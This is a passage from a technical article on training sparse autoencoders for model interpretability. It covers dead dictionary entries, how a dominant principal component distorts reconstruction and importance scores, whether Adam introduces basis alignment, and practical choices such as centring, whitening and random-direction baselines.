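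Training can revive dead entries, but often too slowly. An SAE subtracts a learned bias vector from every activation, and this bias could in principle absorb the mean. But the active entries learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the mean after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of the entries were still dead.

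Setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training avoids the wait for training to move it there. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of dictionary entries were dead after training without centring, and almost none were dead with it. A centred SAE with 2,048 entries also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 entries captured 73.

Language models are less prone to this problem. Simon and colleagues trained an SAE without dead features on every language model they tried, though some models needed more than one attempt at the learning rate.

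### One direction can dominate an SAE's scores

Massive activations cause a different problem for SAEs, which centring doesn't solve because an extreme value on a few tokens hardly moves the mean but greatly increases the variance. In the artificial stream with a rare spike, the spike affects one entry in a million but accounts for half of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held at least 70% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, and up to 99.9%. This makes an SAE's reconstruction score misleading. If the component holds a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained fraction is

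$$F_{\text{total}}=w\,F_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so $F_{\text{rest}}\approx F_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the first component's share of the variance, and $F_{\text{total}}$ and $F_{\text{rest}}$ are the fractions of variance left unexplained overall and outside that component. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

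The same component also distorts which entries seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much deleting each one hurt the model's predictions, then looked for matching entries in SAEs trained from other random starts. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked entries had no match, compared with about 27 in a typical random sample of 50.

This happens because there are many ways to build the same direction. Let $v$ be the first component, $u$ any perpendicular unit vector, and $\varphi$ an angle below 90 degrees. Then

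$$v=\frac{(\cos\varphi\,v+\sin\varphi\,u)+(\cos\varphi\,v-\sin\varphi\,u)}{2\cos\varphi}.$$

Two entries can thus reconstruct $v$ exactly while their parts along $u$ cancel. Nothing in a TopK SAE favors one $u$ over another, so each run learns a different combination. Deleting one entry breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error along $u$. In four models, removing only the part of an entry outside the first component caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by deleting the whole entry.

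A penalty on activation size would favour a single well-aligned entry over the pair, which at $\varphi=60°$ needs twice the total activation. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 entries with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan also found a fix that doesn't change the SAE's objective. They removed the first component from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the reconstruction. In affected models, the share of the top 50 entries with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage.

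None of this depends on the coordinates, because the first component rotates with the data. An SAE could pass the rotation test perfectly and still have both problems.

### Could Adam align an SAE with the coordinates?

An SAE's loss doesn't favour the stored coordinates, because it stays the same if we rotate the activations along with the encoder weights, decoder weights and bias. But Adam's steps depend on the basis, so an SAE trained with Adam could learn directions that line up with the coordinates even if the language model's features don't.

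Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to rotate the activations and retrain the SAE. If the alignment comes from the activations, the new decoder directions will still line up with the original coordinates after the analyst rotates them back, but if it comes from the SAE's own optimizer, they will line up with the rotated axes instead. Kurtosis across coordinates is a convenient measure of alignment, since it is about 3 for a random decoder direction and much higher for one concentrated on a few coordinates.

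The effect may be modest. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that one SAE's loss levelled off early in training, while its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Random directions are spread over all coordinates, so Adam can't have aligned these strongly with coordinates by then. But this was a single SAE, and the directions in others may move further.

In the closest experiment, Simon and colleagues tested whether Adam was making the bias learn slowly. They switched to SignSGD, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and the bias still learned much more slowly than the entries. This doesn't settle the question of alignment, because SignSGD, like Adam, depends on the basis.

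The basis could greatly affect how fast the bias learns. At a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam moves each entry of the bias by roughly 0.0003 per step at most. If the mean is 1,000 in a single coordinate, the bias needs more than three million steps to reach it. If a rotation spreads the same mean evenly over 1,000 coordinates, each entry only has to reach about 32, which takes about 105,000 steps. An SAE trained on uncentred activations could therefore fail the rotation test just because its bias learned faster in one basis, so researchers should subtract the mean from the activations before running the test.

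### Practical choices

Centring prevents a constant offset from producing dead SAE entries, and the ordinary mean is usually a good enough centre. But when a few tokens have extremely long vectors, they pull the mean away from the typical token, and subtracting it can produce more dead entries. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the mean raised the share of dead entries before training from 58% to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, lowered it to zero. Unlike the median of each coordinate taken separately, the geometric median is also rotation-equivariant, because rotation preserves distances.

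Sink tokens need separate treatment because they can dominate the variance even after centring. Dropping the first token is the simplest option, but analysts should check that it worked. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens also carry massive activations. Removing the component itself is better in such a model. Reporting the reconstruction error outside the first component helps identify dictionaries that score well overall but reconstruct the remaining variance poorly.

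The right normalization depends on the problem. Dividing each vector by its length, as Liu and Han did before ICA, keeps a few very large vectors from dominating the fit. Centring is still needed, because a constant offset points the same way in every token even after this division. Whitening helps when a few directions hold almost all the variance. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, and 73% of SAE entries were dead before training even with centring. Whitening eliminated these dead entries. It also equalizes variance, as standardizing coordinates does, but without depending on the basis, though it can amplify noise in directions that barely vary.

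A random-direction baseline guards against crediting a method with structure that any direction would show. A claim about residual coordinates is supported if the same analysis gives a weaker result on randomly rotated axes. For learned directions, random directions should go through the whole procedure, including labelling by annotators who don't know which directions are random. For groups of neurons, the natural baseline is random groups of the same size, because rotating neurons would discard a basis that the architecture privileges.
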